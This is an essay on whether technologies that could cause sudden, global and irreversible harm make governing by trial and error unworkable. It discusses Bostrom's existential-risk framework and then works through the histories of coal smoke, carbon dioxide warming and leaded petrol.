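# Whether technologies with sudden, global and irreversible harms differ in kind from earlier industrial technologies

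## The claim that some technologies leave no room for error

For most of the history of industrial technology, societies have dealt with the injuries it causes after they happen. When steam boilers exploded in factories and on riverboats, engineers and legislators responded with pressure standards and inspections. This way of governing a technology, by using it, observing the damage and correcting the rules, is usually called trial and error. Since the middle of the twentieth century, a number of writers have argued that trial and error cannot work for certain newer technologies, because one failure could do worldwide, permanent damage before anyone had time to react. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, and writers have since added engineered organisms and artificial intelligence. They usually contrast these technologies with coal, leaded petrol and CFCs (the chlorofluorocarbon gases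 once common in refrigerators and spray cans), whose damage supposedly built up slowly enough for people to notice and correct it.

How regulators should treat the newer technologies depends on whether the contrast holds. If these technologies only make mistakes more damaging, regulators can carry on as before with more money and more caution. If nobody can learn from the mistakes at all, regulators have to get the rules right beforehand, from theory and forecasts, and people will have to give up real benefits to avoid harms that nobody has seen.

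### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the strongest early version of the claim in *Existential Risks* (2002). He first sorts risks by scope and intensity. *Scope* is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a local group or all of humankind. *Intensity* is how badly the outcome would affect each member. People can recover from an *endurable* outcome, or at least cope with it. A *terminal* outcome kills them or irreversibly cripples them, taking away most of their chance of living the life they aspire to, as a life sentence in prison would. Three scopes and two intensities make six categories, and Bostrom gives examples for five of them.

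| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | Death |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

He defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. If that outcome occurs, it is an existential catastrophe. He also grades risks by probability, meaning the best current subjective estimate, so a danger that later turns out to be physically impossible was still a risk while nobody could rule it out.

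The argument starts with the claim that people formed their attitudes to danger, and learned to handle it, through hazards that kept coming back. Bostrom lists dangerous animals, hostile tribes, poisonous food, car accidents, the Chernobyl and Bhopal disasters, earthquakes, both world wars, influenza, smallpox, plague and AIDS. Disasters of these types happened many times, so people could try a response, see it fail and try another.

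Bostrom then argues that all of these disasters were endurable for humankind as a whole. He calls even the worst of them "mere ripples" because they neither changed the total of human suffering and happiness much nor decided the long-term fate of the species. He counts a disaster as endurable if humankind can recover from it, as it could from a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. He adds that endurable does not mean acceptable, and that the same war can be terminal for a persecuted people. This is a cold way to judge the Second World War, and it depends entirely on taking the species as the unit. Bostrom (2013) later offered some evidence in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, a graph of world population over the last century on which the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust barely show. The graph supports his claim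 about survival but not his claim about suffering.

Bostrom thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century apart from comets and asteroids, so no culture has had any practice with them. Nor can anyone get practice now, because a species cannot go through an existential catastrophe and do better next time. He therefore considers the reactive approach, "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", unworkable. He argues that foresight has to replace it, together with a willingness to take preventive action and accept the moral and economic sacrifices involved. He is more guarded about institutions and says only that humanity cannot *necessarily* rely on the norms and policies that grew out of other dangers, because existential risks are "a different kind of beast" and fear is a poor guide to something nobody has ever witnessed.

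If a technology causes human extinction, no one is left to revise the regulations. This central inference is close to a tautology, so it is hard to attack. People can still disagree about which technologies could cause extinction, and the six categories do not settle that because they sort outcomes, not technologies. In his paper, Bostrom counts moderate global warming as endurable but lists runaway warming among the ways intelligent life could end. He thinks an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have been existential, while a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be. The claim that a technology leaves no room for error is therefore a claim about the worst outcome it could produce and how likely that outcome is.

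In a footnote, Bostrom observes that impacts by small meteors help scientists estimate the probability of a species-destroying one. People can therefore sometimes learn about a terminal event from milder ones, though he thinks that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent. Towards the end of the paper, he contrasts a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, which may be good enough even if it leaks, with a ban on destructive nanobots (hypothetical microscopic machines that copy themselves in the wild), where a single breach could be terminal. This is probably his most useful passage for comparing real technologies, because it suggests investigating how many times a rule can fail before nobody can recover from the harm.

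Even if trial and error fails for some technology, it does not follow that foresight or any other approach would succeed. By 2013 Bostrom was warning that societies would have to get their precautions "sufficiently right the first time", that few institutions can do this consistently, and that poor imitations can easily backfire, for instance when governments use speculative dangers to justify aggression or restrict civil liberties. He thought the net result could be more existential risk.

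### What trial and error needs

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, traces the method to thinkers such as Karl Popper and Charles Lindblom. Popper wanted social change to proceed by experiments in a limited part of society. Lindblom thought planners know too little to do more than muddle through in small steps.

Correcting a technology's harms after they occur works only under certain conditions. Somebody has to notice the harm and identify its cause, since a correction aimed at the wrong cause won't help. People who are able to act have to survive. Once they act, the damage has to stop, or they have to be able to repair it. A law-review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, groups the requirements for managing technological risk into two categories, sufficient knowledge and sufficient capacity for control.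 The first two conditions fall under knowledge and the others under control.

Bostrom's argument is about survival, but the other conditions can fail too. The political scientists Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse made that point about ordinary pollution in *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), fourteen years before his paper. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. American industry was using more than sixty thousand chemicals, too many to monitor properly. Causes were also hard to trace. In the early and mid-1970s the popular media treated chemicals as the main suspected cause of environmental cancer, but most researchers thought tobacco and diet were much more important, and most careful estimates attributed only 4 to 10 per cent of cancer deaths to chemicals and air and water pollution combined.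 Repair can also be slow, as with a contaminated aquifer, which can take centuries to regenerate.

Morone and Woodhouse count slowness as one of the things that make trial and error hard, because a harm that takes decades to show keeps accumulating in the meantime. This is hard to reconcile with the usual contrast, in which the older technologies' slowness saved people from them.

They had expected to find that the United States had regulated risky technologies badly, but found that civilian technologies had so far caused no catastrophe there. They allowed that this could be luck, or that some of the damage had yet to surface. They pursued the explanation that regulators had supplemented trial and error by building in protections beforehand, sometimes assuming the worst where they knew little, and testing for harm instead of waiting for it. A few decades without a catastrophe in one country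 is weak evidence about rare disasters. The finding about method seems better supported, and it means that regulators were already using foresight on technologies that supposedly let them learn from mistakes.

The survival condition also requires that survivors be able to correct the error. Bostrom imagines a world government that makes itself secure against revolt, perhaps through advanced surveillance, and then permanently halts progress. Its subjects might know what was wrong and what had caused it, but still be unable to correct it.

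### Four features of a harm

Whether the conditions hold depends largely on how fast a harm comes, how far it spreads, whether anyone can undo it and how much warning people get.

*Latency* is the time between an act and the appearance of the harm it causes. Sunburn appears the same evening, but skin cancer from the same sunshine may take decades. *Reach* is how far a harm extends beyond the place and people that caused it. A kitchen fire in an isolated cottage endangers only that household, but in a block of flats it can endanger the neighbours too. A harm is *non-local* when nobody can confine it to the place and people that caused it.

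A harm is *irreversible* if nobody can undo it on a timescale that matters to the people affected, so anyone who uses the word has to state the timescale. A two-hundred-year-old oak can grow back, but not within the lifetime of the person who felled it. A *warning* is evidence of a harm, available while people can still prevent it. The evidence can come from theory, small-scale trials or early damage. The smell of gas is a warning if someone notices it before striking a match.

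No single feature settles whether people can learn to manage a technology by trial and error. Morone and Woodhouse report that a pesticide chemical leak in late 1984 at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people and injured nearly two hundred thousand. The harm followed the leak very quickly, and the deaths were irreversible. But the harm stayed in the region of the plant, its source was obvious, and regulators and engineers elsewhere could learn from it. Trial and error can work even when harm is sudden, and if anything it handles fast, local, visible accidents best.

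Reversibility, a property of harms, is easy to confuse with revocability, a property of technologies. A technology is *irrevocable* if nobody can withdraw it once it has been released or made known, whether or not people can repair its harms. A manufacturer can withdraw a drug that causes birth defects, but the children's injuries remain. Burglary victims can replace stolen goods and buy better locks, even though nobody can withdraw the knowledge of how to pick a lock.

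Van de Poel makes a similar distinction in his sixteen conditions for responsible experiments with technology. One condition is to avoid lock-in, where a society is so committed to one technology that switching becomes much harder. Another is that harm should be reversible or, failing that, that the victims should receive compensation. Lock-in is weaker than irrevocability, since a society can escape it with difficulty, but it causes a similar problem. David Collingridge described this problem as a dilemma of control. Nobody knows a technology's social effects while it is young and easy to change, and by the time the effects are clear, the technology is often too entrenched to change easily.

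Bostrom fears irrevocable knowledge that brings irreversible, non-local harm. In 2013 he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball stands for any discovery that is easy to use, does extremely widespread harm and allows no feasible defence. He later developed the vulnerable world hypothesis from this image.

### Permanent without being sudden

Bostrom's 2002 classification of disasters separates suddenness from permanence, which discussions of technologies that leave no room for error tend to conflate. A *bang* is a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, in which Earth's intelligent life goes extinct. In a *whimper*, a civilisation of technologically enhanced beings arises and then evolves, gradually but irrevocably, until the things people value have all but disappeared. His main example is competition, in which beings who devote part of their resources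 to activities they merely enjoy lose out to beings who devote everything to competing.

Such a process could take a very long time. He argues that near-term choices might still settle the outcome, because the process could prove impossible to halt once it is under way, and the only feasible remedy may be never to let it start. The scenario is extremely speculative, but its structure is not unusual. The last chance to prevent the damage comes well before the damage appears, so a society watching for damage would see nothing wrong when it lost that chance. Bostrom's 2013 classification sorts existential risks into human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation of humanity's potential and later ruination, and the definitions no longer refer to speed.

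### Three meanings of "different in kind"

People who say that these technologies differ in kind from earlier ones may mean that governing by trial and error stops working. Bostrom makes this claim, which is stronger than saying that trial and error becomes more harmful or less reliable. James Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, accepts it and restates it in terms he takes from Gregory Bateson. Organisms learn from their errors, and they also learn how to learn, forming habits that carry over to a whole class of problems. Existential risk requires these habits without the errors that normally produce them. How much carries over from boilers and chemical plants is a question of fact. If a lot does, trial and error on smaller hazards still helps in managing existential risk.

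The claim may also mean that there are no intermediate cases, so that every technology falls on one side of a line. Burton objects that Bostrom's scheme has discrete levels where he would expect gradations. He also objects that it encourages people to think of a catastrophe as a single event that happens or doesn't, when most catastrophes have a process leading up to them in which someone might intervene. The 2013 version has finer steps, with a separate level for harms that affect many generations but not all, but Burton thinks the revision also reinforced the special status of the top category. Extinction itself has no degrees, but he seems right about the process leading up to it, which can have many stages.

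The difference in kind is also often meant morally, in the sense that the loss is of another order because it ends all future generations. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believes most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Bostrom calculates that a population of one billion, sustained for a billion years with lifespans of about a century, would amount to 10¹⁶ lives, not counting any future beyond the Earth.

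The sum gives a life that has not begun the same value as a life in progress, and many people reject that. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that defining existential risk by lost value commits the whole field to a utilitarian and longtermist ethics that most people do not share. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, makes the related complaint that Bostrom's criteria for what counts as existential are too selective and that the field has neglected the large body of work on genocide. A people that is wiped out cannot learn from the error either, even if outsiders do.

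A harm can fit one of the three meanings without fitting the others. A slow process that ended in extinction would be a loss of Parfit's sort, but it might still leave decades to correct course. A worldwide poisoning that spared half of humanity but could not be cleaned up would make trial and error unworkable without ending future generations. From here on, "different in kind" means that a method of governing stops working. The cases from coal to artificial intelligence also bear on the other two meanings, but this one has the advantage that people who disagree about the value of future lives can check it against the same facts.

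## Coal and carbon dioxide

Burning coal does two separate kinds of harm. The smoke injures people nearby, often within days. The carbon dioxide is invisible, spreads through the whole atmosphere and warms the planet over decades. People who describe coal's harm as slow and correctable seem to be combining the slowness of the warming with the fact that smoke pollution can be corrected.

### Smoke and crowded towns

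The harm came fast in the industrial towns. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney, in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (1998), estimated that life expectancy at birth in the larger provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s, when it was about 41 for England and Wales as a whole. Life expectancy in these cities did not rise clearly above its 1820s level until the 1870s. Other historians have questioned how steep the drop in the 1830s was, but the gap between town and country is not in doubt.

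Contemporaries could also see the harm without waiting decades for evidence. In 1842 the reformer Edwin Chadwick reported that members of labourers' families in Manchester died at an average age of 17, compared with 38 in rural Rutland. His averages exaggerate the contrast, because fast-growing towns had many small children, the age group most likely to die.

Coal smoke caused only part of the extra mortality in British towns. Districts with a lot of coal-burning industry also tended to be crowded and poor, so simply comparing districts would overstate the harm from smoke. In *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy* (2018), Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon avoided this problem by using wind direction, since a district downwind of the factories gets more smoke than one upwind without necessarily being any poorer. They concluded that industrial coal use explained about a third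 of the extra mortality in the 1850s. Sewage, dirty water and overcrowding presumably account for most of the rest.

The towns eventually became healthier. John Snow traced a cholera outbreak to a London water pump in 1854, London built its main sewers over the next two decades, and Parliament passed a general Public Health Act in 1875. A labourer's child born in Manchester in 1835 would probably have died long before that Act.

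Early industrial towns fit poorly with the premise that industrial harms emerged slowly enough for societies to correct them. The harm appeared within about a decade, and correcting it took two generations. Industrialisation made later generations much richer and healthier, but many people who lived in the towns during its early decades were harmed without benefiting. Farming seems to have followed the same pattern over a far longer period, with early farmers sicker than the foragers before them. Society learned from these mistakes only if we count people born long after them as part of it.

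Some of these harms existed before the factories. Since ancient Rome, large cities had often lost more people to disease than they gained from births, and poor children had always worked. But these older problems can't explain why life expectancy in the cities fell in the 1830s, or why more infants died downwind of the factories. Not every technology hurts people before it helps them, since vaccination did good almost at once.

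Smoke control took even longer than sewers. The diarist John Evelyn complained to Charles II about London's coal smoke in 1661. Parliament passed a law against smoke from London's furnaces in 1853, but the law did not cover household fires. Fogs in 1873, 1880 and 1892 noticeably raised the city's death rate. In 1930 a fog in the industrial Meuse valley in Belgium killed about sixty people, and Jean Firket, one of the investigators, calculated that a similar fog in London might kill about 3,200.

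From 5 to 9 December 1952, cold, still air trapped coal smoke over London. The government counted about 4,000 extra deaths, not far from Firket's number. Michelle Bell and Devra Davis's *Reassessment of the London Fog of 1952* (2001) raised the estimate to about 12,000 by including deaths up to February 1953 that officials had blamed on influenza. Flu probably caused some of those deaths, but only an unusually severe epidemic would have caused most of them.

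In 1956 Parliament passed the Clean Air Act, which let local councils ban smoke in designated zones and paid householders most of the cost of converting their grates. The air cleared, though the Act was only part of the reason, because many households were switching to gas and electricity anyway. When similar weather returned in December 1962, the fog killed about 700 people.

Trial and error worked on smoke, three centuries after Evelyn's complaint. It helped that anyone could see where the smoke came from and that one parliament had authority over nearly all the chimneys. Smoke also leaves the air within days or weeks, so the damage stops soon after the burning does. Carbon dioxide is invisible, its sources fall under many governments, and it stays in the air and does damage long after the burning stops.

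### Eighty years of warnings

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through and absorbs some of the heat that the Earth radiates back towards space. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who was trying to explain the ice ages, calculated by hand that doubling the amount in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. He thought that burning coal would take a very long time to produce such a change, and he didn't consider it a harm. In a popular book of 1908 he looked forward to the milder climate.

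Nobody acted on it, and most physicists came to think that he was wrong. Laboratory measurements suggested that the carbon dioxide and water vapour already in the air absorbed nearly all the heat they could, so adding more would make no difference. But the physicists were mistakenly treating the atmosphere as a single slab. Heat escapes to space from the high, thin air, and extra carbon dioxide there reduces how much escapes, even when the air near the ground is already opaque to heat.

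Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, revived the idea in 1938 with data. He estimated that burning fuel had released about 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the previous half-century and that roughly three-quarters of it had stayed in the air. He also collected temperature records from about 200 weather stations, which showed warming of about 0.005°C a year. He calculated that carbon dioxide accounted for 0.003°C of that. Callendar, too, expected the effect to be beneficial, because it would hold off the next ice age. Meteorologists were mostly sceptical of his data, and from about 1940 the world stopped warming for about three decades.

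Coal probably contributed to the pause. The sulphur in its smoke forms fine particles that reflect sunlight, which cancelled some of the warming from the carbon dioxide. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, found in its 2021 report that cleaning such particles out of the air causes some net warming in scenarios with low emissions. Cutting methane, another greenhouse gas, can offset part of that warming.

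Callendar's critics could still argue that the ocean would absorb most of the extra carbon dioxide, until Charles David Keeling's measurements settled the question. He began measuring continuously in March 1958 on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, far from any factory. His first reading was about 313 parts per million, and within a few years he could show that the level was rising every year. President Johnson's science advisers devoted part of a 1965 report to the problem. They did not suggest burning less fuel, and the only remedy they discussed was spreading reflective particles over the ocean.

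In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences asked a group under the meteorologist Jule Charney to assess the computer models. The group concluded that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the world by about 3°C, with a range from 1.5 to 4.5°C. It also noted that the ocean, which takes up heat slowly, could delay visible warming by decades. The report's foreword included a warning to governments that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

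Governments mostly waited. A second Academy report, in 1983, recommended more research and found no case yet for moving away from fossil fuels. When governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, the air held about 356 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The level had reached 426.8 by 2025, according to World Meteorological Organization (WMO) figures in National Herald's *Earth accumulating heat at accelerating rate* (2026).

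There was plenty of scientific uncertainty during the years of inaction, and waiting did little to reduce it. In 2021, after 42 years of research with far better computers, the IPCC still gave 3°C as its best estimate and had narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* (Katzenstein, 2025) cites the political scientist Bentley Allan's argument that scientists got climate onto the political agenda while large uncertainties remained, by presenting it as a security threat with potentially catastrophic consequences.

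All four warnings were based on theory and measurement. They came decades before ordinary people could have noticed any damage, which was not until around the end of the century.

### Why the warming stays

Warming from carbon dioxide builds up slowly, but it lasts long after emissions stop. *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions* (Solomon, Plattner and colleagues, 2009) reports model results in which air temperatures do not drop significantly for at least 1,000 years after emissions stop completely. The ocean and land keep absorbing carbon dioxide, so the air gradually traps less heat, which on its own would cool the planet. But the ocean, which has been limiting the warming by absorbing heat, absorbs less as its deep water warms, and this nearly cancels the cooling.

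The harm therefore cannot be reversed for about forty generations. A 2009 press release from Solomon's agency, NOAA, said that "to a large extent, there's no going back." If carbon dioxide peaked above 600 parts per million, Solomon and colleagues expected the sea to rise by at least 0.4 to 1 metre because water expands as it warms, not counting any melting ice. They also expected lasting losses of dry-season rainfall in several regions, comparable to those of the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s.

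If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, the warming it causes would more or less stop too, but the warming that has already happened would remain. People often think that decades of further warming are already "in the pipeline" whatever anyone does. That applies to a different scenario, in which people keep emitting just enough to hold the concentration steady while the ocean slowly warms in response.

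Solomon and colleagues also assumed that nobody would remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. According to the IPCC, if people kept removing more than they emitted, the warming from carbon dioxide would gradually reverse. Removing a tonne could lower the concentration by up to 10 per cent less than emitting a tonne raises it. Sea level would respond far more slowly, taking several centuries to millennia to start falling even with large removals. Without removals, the IPCC expects a rise of about 2 to 3 metres over the next 2,000 years if warming stays at 1.5°C, although it has low confidence in projections that far ahead.

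### What one year of emissions adds

Because the warming lasts, people's total emissions to date matter more than their emissions in any one year. The IPCC's best estimate is 1.65°C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon emitted. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 (44/12) tonnes of carbon dioxide, so this comes to 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

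The relationship between cumulative carbon dioxide emissions and warming is close to linear, partly by coincidence. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before it. But as emissions accumulate, the ocean and land absorb a smaller share of them, and the ocean takes up heat less readily. These effects roughly balance, so a tonne emitted in 2026 causes about as much warming as a tonne emitted in 1926.

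CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by the Australian research agency, projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use. The warming from that one year is:

43.3 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.02°C

The likely range runs from about 0.012 to 0.027°C. Fifty years at the same rate would add about 1°C.

A year of emissions warms the planet by about 0.02°C, which is too little for anyone to notice. The IPCC estimates that natural variation can raise or lower a single year's average temperature by about 0.25°C, as much as thirteen years of emissions. Katharine Ricke and Ken Caldeira found in *Maximum Warming Occurs about One Decade after a Carbon Dioxide Emission* (2014) that the warming from a single release peaks after roughly ten years. That is much slower than the effects of smoke, but politicians could manage a delay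 of that length. The effect of any one decision, however, is so small that it takes far longer than a decade to distinguish from natural variation.

The same problem affects corrections, and this is probably the greatest obstacle to trial and error. In 2020 the pandemic cut fossil emissions by 5.7 per cent, the largest drop since 1960 in CSIRO's figures. That was about 2 billion tonnes, which avoided 0.001°C of warming. The IPCC reports that scientists could not detect any effect on global temperature, or even any slowing in the growth of carbon dioxide in the air. It expects the difference in temperature trends between a future with strong cuts and one with high emissions to take around 20 years to become discernible, so a government that tried a climate policy would leave office before it could tell whether the policy had worked.

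Meanwhile, continued emissions commit the world to more warming. The table gives CSIRO's estimates of how much carbon dioxide people can still emit before warming passes each limit. The last column shows how quickly emissions would have to reach zero if they fell in a straight line from the 2026 level.

| Limit | Remaining CO₂ (billion tonnes) | Years left at the 2026 rate | Years to reach zero in a straight line |
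|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 150 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 1.7°C | 510 | 12 | 24 |
| 2°C | 1,035 | 24 | 48 |

(The gap between the 1.5°C and 2°C budgets is 885 billion tonnes, which at 0.45°C per 1,000 gives only 0.4°C. The budgets leave the other tenth for methane and other pollutants.)

The amount left for 1.5°C happens to be the same 150 billion tonnes that Callendar thought industry had released in half a century.

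Even if every government agreed today to end emissions over thirty years and succeeded, the world would still emit about 650 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide on the way down, adding 0.3°C of warming that would last for centuries. Dan Tong and colleagues reached a similar total, about 658 billion tonnes, in *Committed Emissions from Existing Energy Infrastructure Jeopardize 1.5°C Climate Target* (2019) by adding up what the world's existing power stations, factories, vehicles and boilers would emit over their normal lifetimes. Owners could scrap this equipment early, but someone would have to pay for it, so the commitment is economic rather than physical. Measured temperatures reflect only past emissions, so they don't include the warming this equipment would still cause.

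### Going past 1.5°C

In Paris in 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Warming is now very close to 1.5°C. WMO's *State of the Climate 2025* (2026) put 2025 at 1.43 ± 0.13°C above the 1850–1900 average. The first nine months of 2026 averaged about 1.47°C, according to The Business Times' *2026 set to be one of four hottest on record* (2026), with a powerful El Niño (a natural warming of the Pacific) still building. The European climate service Copernicus considers 2026 almost certain to be the second calendar year above 1.5°C, after 2024. The Paris limit refers to the long-term average, so one or two hot years do not breach it, but that average is not far below 1.5°C.

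By November 2025 the WMO was calling it "virtually impossible" to avoid passing 1.5°C of warming, at least temporarily, but said the world could still get back down to 1.5°C by 2100, according to The Independent's *Warning over ‘virtually impossible’ climate goal as global temperatures send shockwaves* (2025). Climate scientists call this path an overshoot.

Reversing the warming looks difficult. Lowering the global temperature by 0.1°C would require removing at least 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about five years of current emissions, on top of offsetting any continuing emissions. The geographer Julia Pongratz told the news agency dpa-AFX, in *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026), that new removal technologies offset only about thirty minutes' worth of fossil emissions in a year. That is roughly 2 million tonnes. Planting forests removes much more, but they take up land and can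 burn.

Bringing temperatures back down would not undo all the effects of warming. Some parts of the climate system have tipping points, thresholds beyond which they change, often abruptly or irreversibly. In *Achieving Net Zero Greenhouse Gas Emissions Critical to Limit Climate Tipping Risks* (2024), Tessa Möller, Annika Högner and colleagues studied four such systems: the Greenland ice sheet, the West Antarctic ice sheet, the main Atlantic current system and the Amazon rainforest. They estimated that following then-current policies through this century would create a 45 per cent chance (range 23 to 71 per cent) of at least one of them tipping by 2300, even if temperatures later fell back below 1.5°C. The exact figure is unreliable because their model was highly simplified and its thresholds are uncertain. Their finding that the risk rises with every tenth of a degree of overshoot, and much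 faster above 2°C, is more robust.

The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by scientists at the University of Exeter, put the central estimate of the tipping point for warm-water coral reefs at 1.2°C of warming and concluded that the reefs are now passing it. Some coral researchers object that reefs decline more gradually and unevenly than the word "tipping" implies. If the report is right, though, coal is contributing to an abrupt loss for people living near the reefs, even though its effect on the climate builds slowly. The temperature is rising by a steady 0.02°C a year, but the damage need not increase at a steady rate.

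### What people did with the time

People have had far more time to act on carbon dioxide than they had with smoke. Forty-seven years ago, the Charney report told governments roughly how much warming to expect and warned them against waiting for it to appear. Since then, fossil emissions have averaged nearly 30 billion tonnes a year, for a total of more than 1,300 billion tonnes. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, that is about 0.6°C of warming, which would be a large part of the warming since 1850.

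CSIRO reports that total emissions grew by 0.3 per cent a year over the last decade, down from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before. Forty economies significantly reduced their fossil emissions over the last decade while continuing to grow. Solar and wind power and electric cars now offset about two-thirds of the emissions growth that rising demand would otherwise cause. Much of this technology was far too expensive in 1979, so some delay was probably unavoidable. But cumulative emissions determine the warming, and they keep rising even when annual emissions grow more slowly.

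The economic historian Joel Mokyr offers a plausible reason for the poor record in IEP Bocconi's *Is Technology our Enemy?*. A country can repair local damage by itself, even at great expense, and it gets the benefit. When the damage is planetary, each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone else, so every country has a reason to delay cuts even if the remedy exists. Mokyr thinks human ingenuity usually fixes the problems it creates, and he expects a technological solution sooner than a political one. The progress with solar power supports him up to a point. But his explanation is incomplete, since governments agreed on a treaty to protect the ozone layer, while Britain took generations to clean up smoke that was killing people in London.

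The case of coal suggests that a slow harm gives people time to act but not much reason to do so. According to UN figures cited in *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen*, greenhouse gas emissions would have to be 18 per cent below the 2025 level by 2030 and 45 per cent below it by 2035 to get back to 1.5°C by the end of the century. Governments' planned measures, if all carried out, would cut emissions by at most 8 per cent by 2030 and 15 per cent by 2035. Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, but Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026) attributes part of the drop to the war in Iran and the jump in oil prices. Coal emissions are still rising, by a projected 0.6 per cent.

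## Leaded petrol and CFCs

If Mokyr's explanation for the slow response to climate change is right, societies should correct a local harm sooner than a planetary one. His article for IEP Bocconi groups CFCs with climate change as planetary problems, and leaded petrol with asbestos as local ones. The two products make a good test because the same man, Thomas Midgley of General Motors, helped invent both in the 1920s. Leaded petrol killed people within two years of going on sale, while nobody has ever identified an individual victim of the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer. Yet the world had almost stopped making CFCs by 2010, 36 years after the first warning, while drivers could still buy leaded petrol in 2021, 96 years after doctors publicly warned the US government against it.

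### The deaths at Bayway

Fuel in an engine's cylinder can explode unevenly, which makes the engine knock and wastes power. In December 1921 Midgley and his colleagues found that adding tetraethyl lead to the fuel stopped the knocking, even at less than a gram of lead per litre. Midgley knew that alcohol also worked, but it had to make up a tenth or more of the fuel and no company could patent it. Leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in February 1923, and the next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up a joint company, Ethyl, to market it.

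The earliest warning was theoretical. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, pointed out that cars would leave lead dust along busy streets and called this a serious menace to public health. Midgley replied to the government that nobody had done any experiments, but that the average street would probably hold too little lead to detect.

At Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, 49 people worked on tetraethyl lead, which passes easily through the skin. David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz report in *A "Gift of God"?* (1985) that five of them died in the last days of October 1924 and that another 35 had hallucinations, tremors and other severe nervous symptoms. Newspapers called the additive "loony gas", and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned it. Thomas Midgley, who had developed leaded petrol, washed his hands in the additive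 in front of reporters, although he had taken time off with lead poisoning the year before.

The deaths were a clear warning, but only about the danger in factories. The doses at Bayway were enormous, and manufacturers could reduce them with closed pipes and better ventilation. Everybody who lived near traffic would still receive small doses, which was the danger Clark had described, and there were no more factory deaths to draw attention to it. Trial and error fixed the part of the harm that people could see, which made the whole product look safe.

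### Kehoe's rule

Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General held a conference in Washington that month. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, and Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, argued against leaded petrol. Henderson had already predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would be running on leaded petrol before the public noticed. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor hired by the companies to investigate the deaths, answered that nobody should throw away such a useful product on the basis of opinions. He said the companies would give it up if anyone could show an actual danger. Jerome Nriagu, an environmental chemist, called this the "show me the data" paradigm in a 1998 history of the dispute.

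Kehoe's rule was reasonable in one respect. Henderson had no measurements from ordinary people, and it is fair to respond to a prediction by asking for facts. But the rule also meant that sales would continue while everyone waited for those facts.

The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which spent about seven months examining 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers. It found no cases of poisoning and reported in January 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. Seven months is far too short to find a disease that takes years to develop. The committee knew this and asked the government to keep investigating as the number of cars grew, but the government didn't. In 1959, when Ethyl wanted to put more lead in each gallon, another Public Health Service committee regretted that nobody had done the studies but approved the increase.

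Kehoe studied the question at a laboratory in Cincinnati that Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont paid for. He also became Ethyl's medical director. For about forty years, most American research on lead in the general population came from him. He held that everyone naturally absorbs some lead, that the body gets rid of it, and that it does no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. American health officials now follow up when a child's level reaches 3.5. To find people without industrial lead in their bodies, Kehoe tested villagers in rural Mexico who had hardly any contact with cars. He found lead in them too and concluded that it was natural, but they had been eating off pottery with a lead glaze.

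Kehoe's rule put the burden of proof on critics, who needed money, years of data and a group of people who had not absorbed the lead. The companies had most of the money and the data. As they sold more leaded petrol, fewer people remained unexposed, and it became harder to prove that the petrol hurt anyone. Such a rule works fairly well when a harm is quick and its victims stand out from their neighbours, but lead did its harm slowly and affected the neighbours too.

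### A baseline from the ice

The comparison group eventually came from geology. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had worked out the age of the Earth by measuring traces of lead in meteorites. Stray lead from the air and people's skin and hair kept contaminating his samples, so he built one of the first ultra-clean laboratories. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965) he estimated that ordinary Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. If he was right, Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones.

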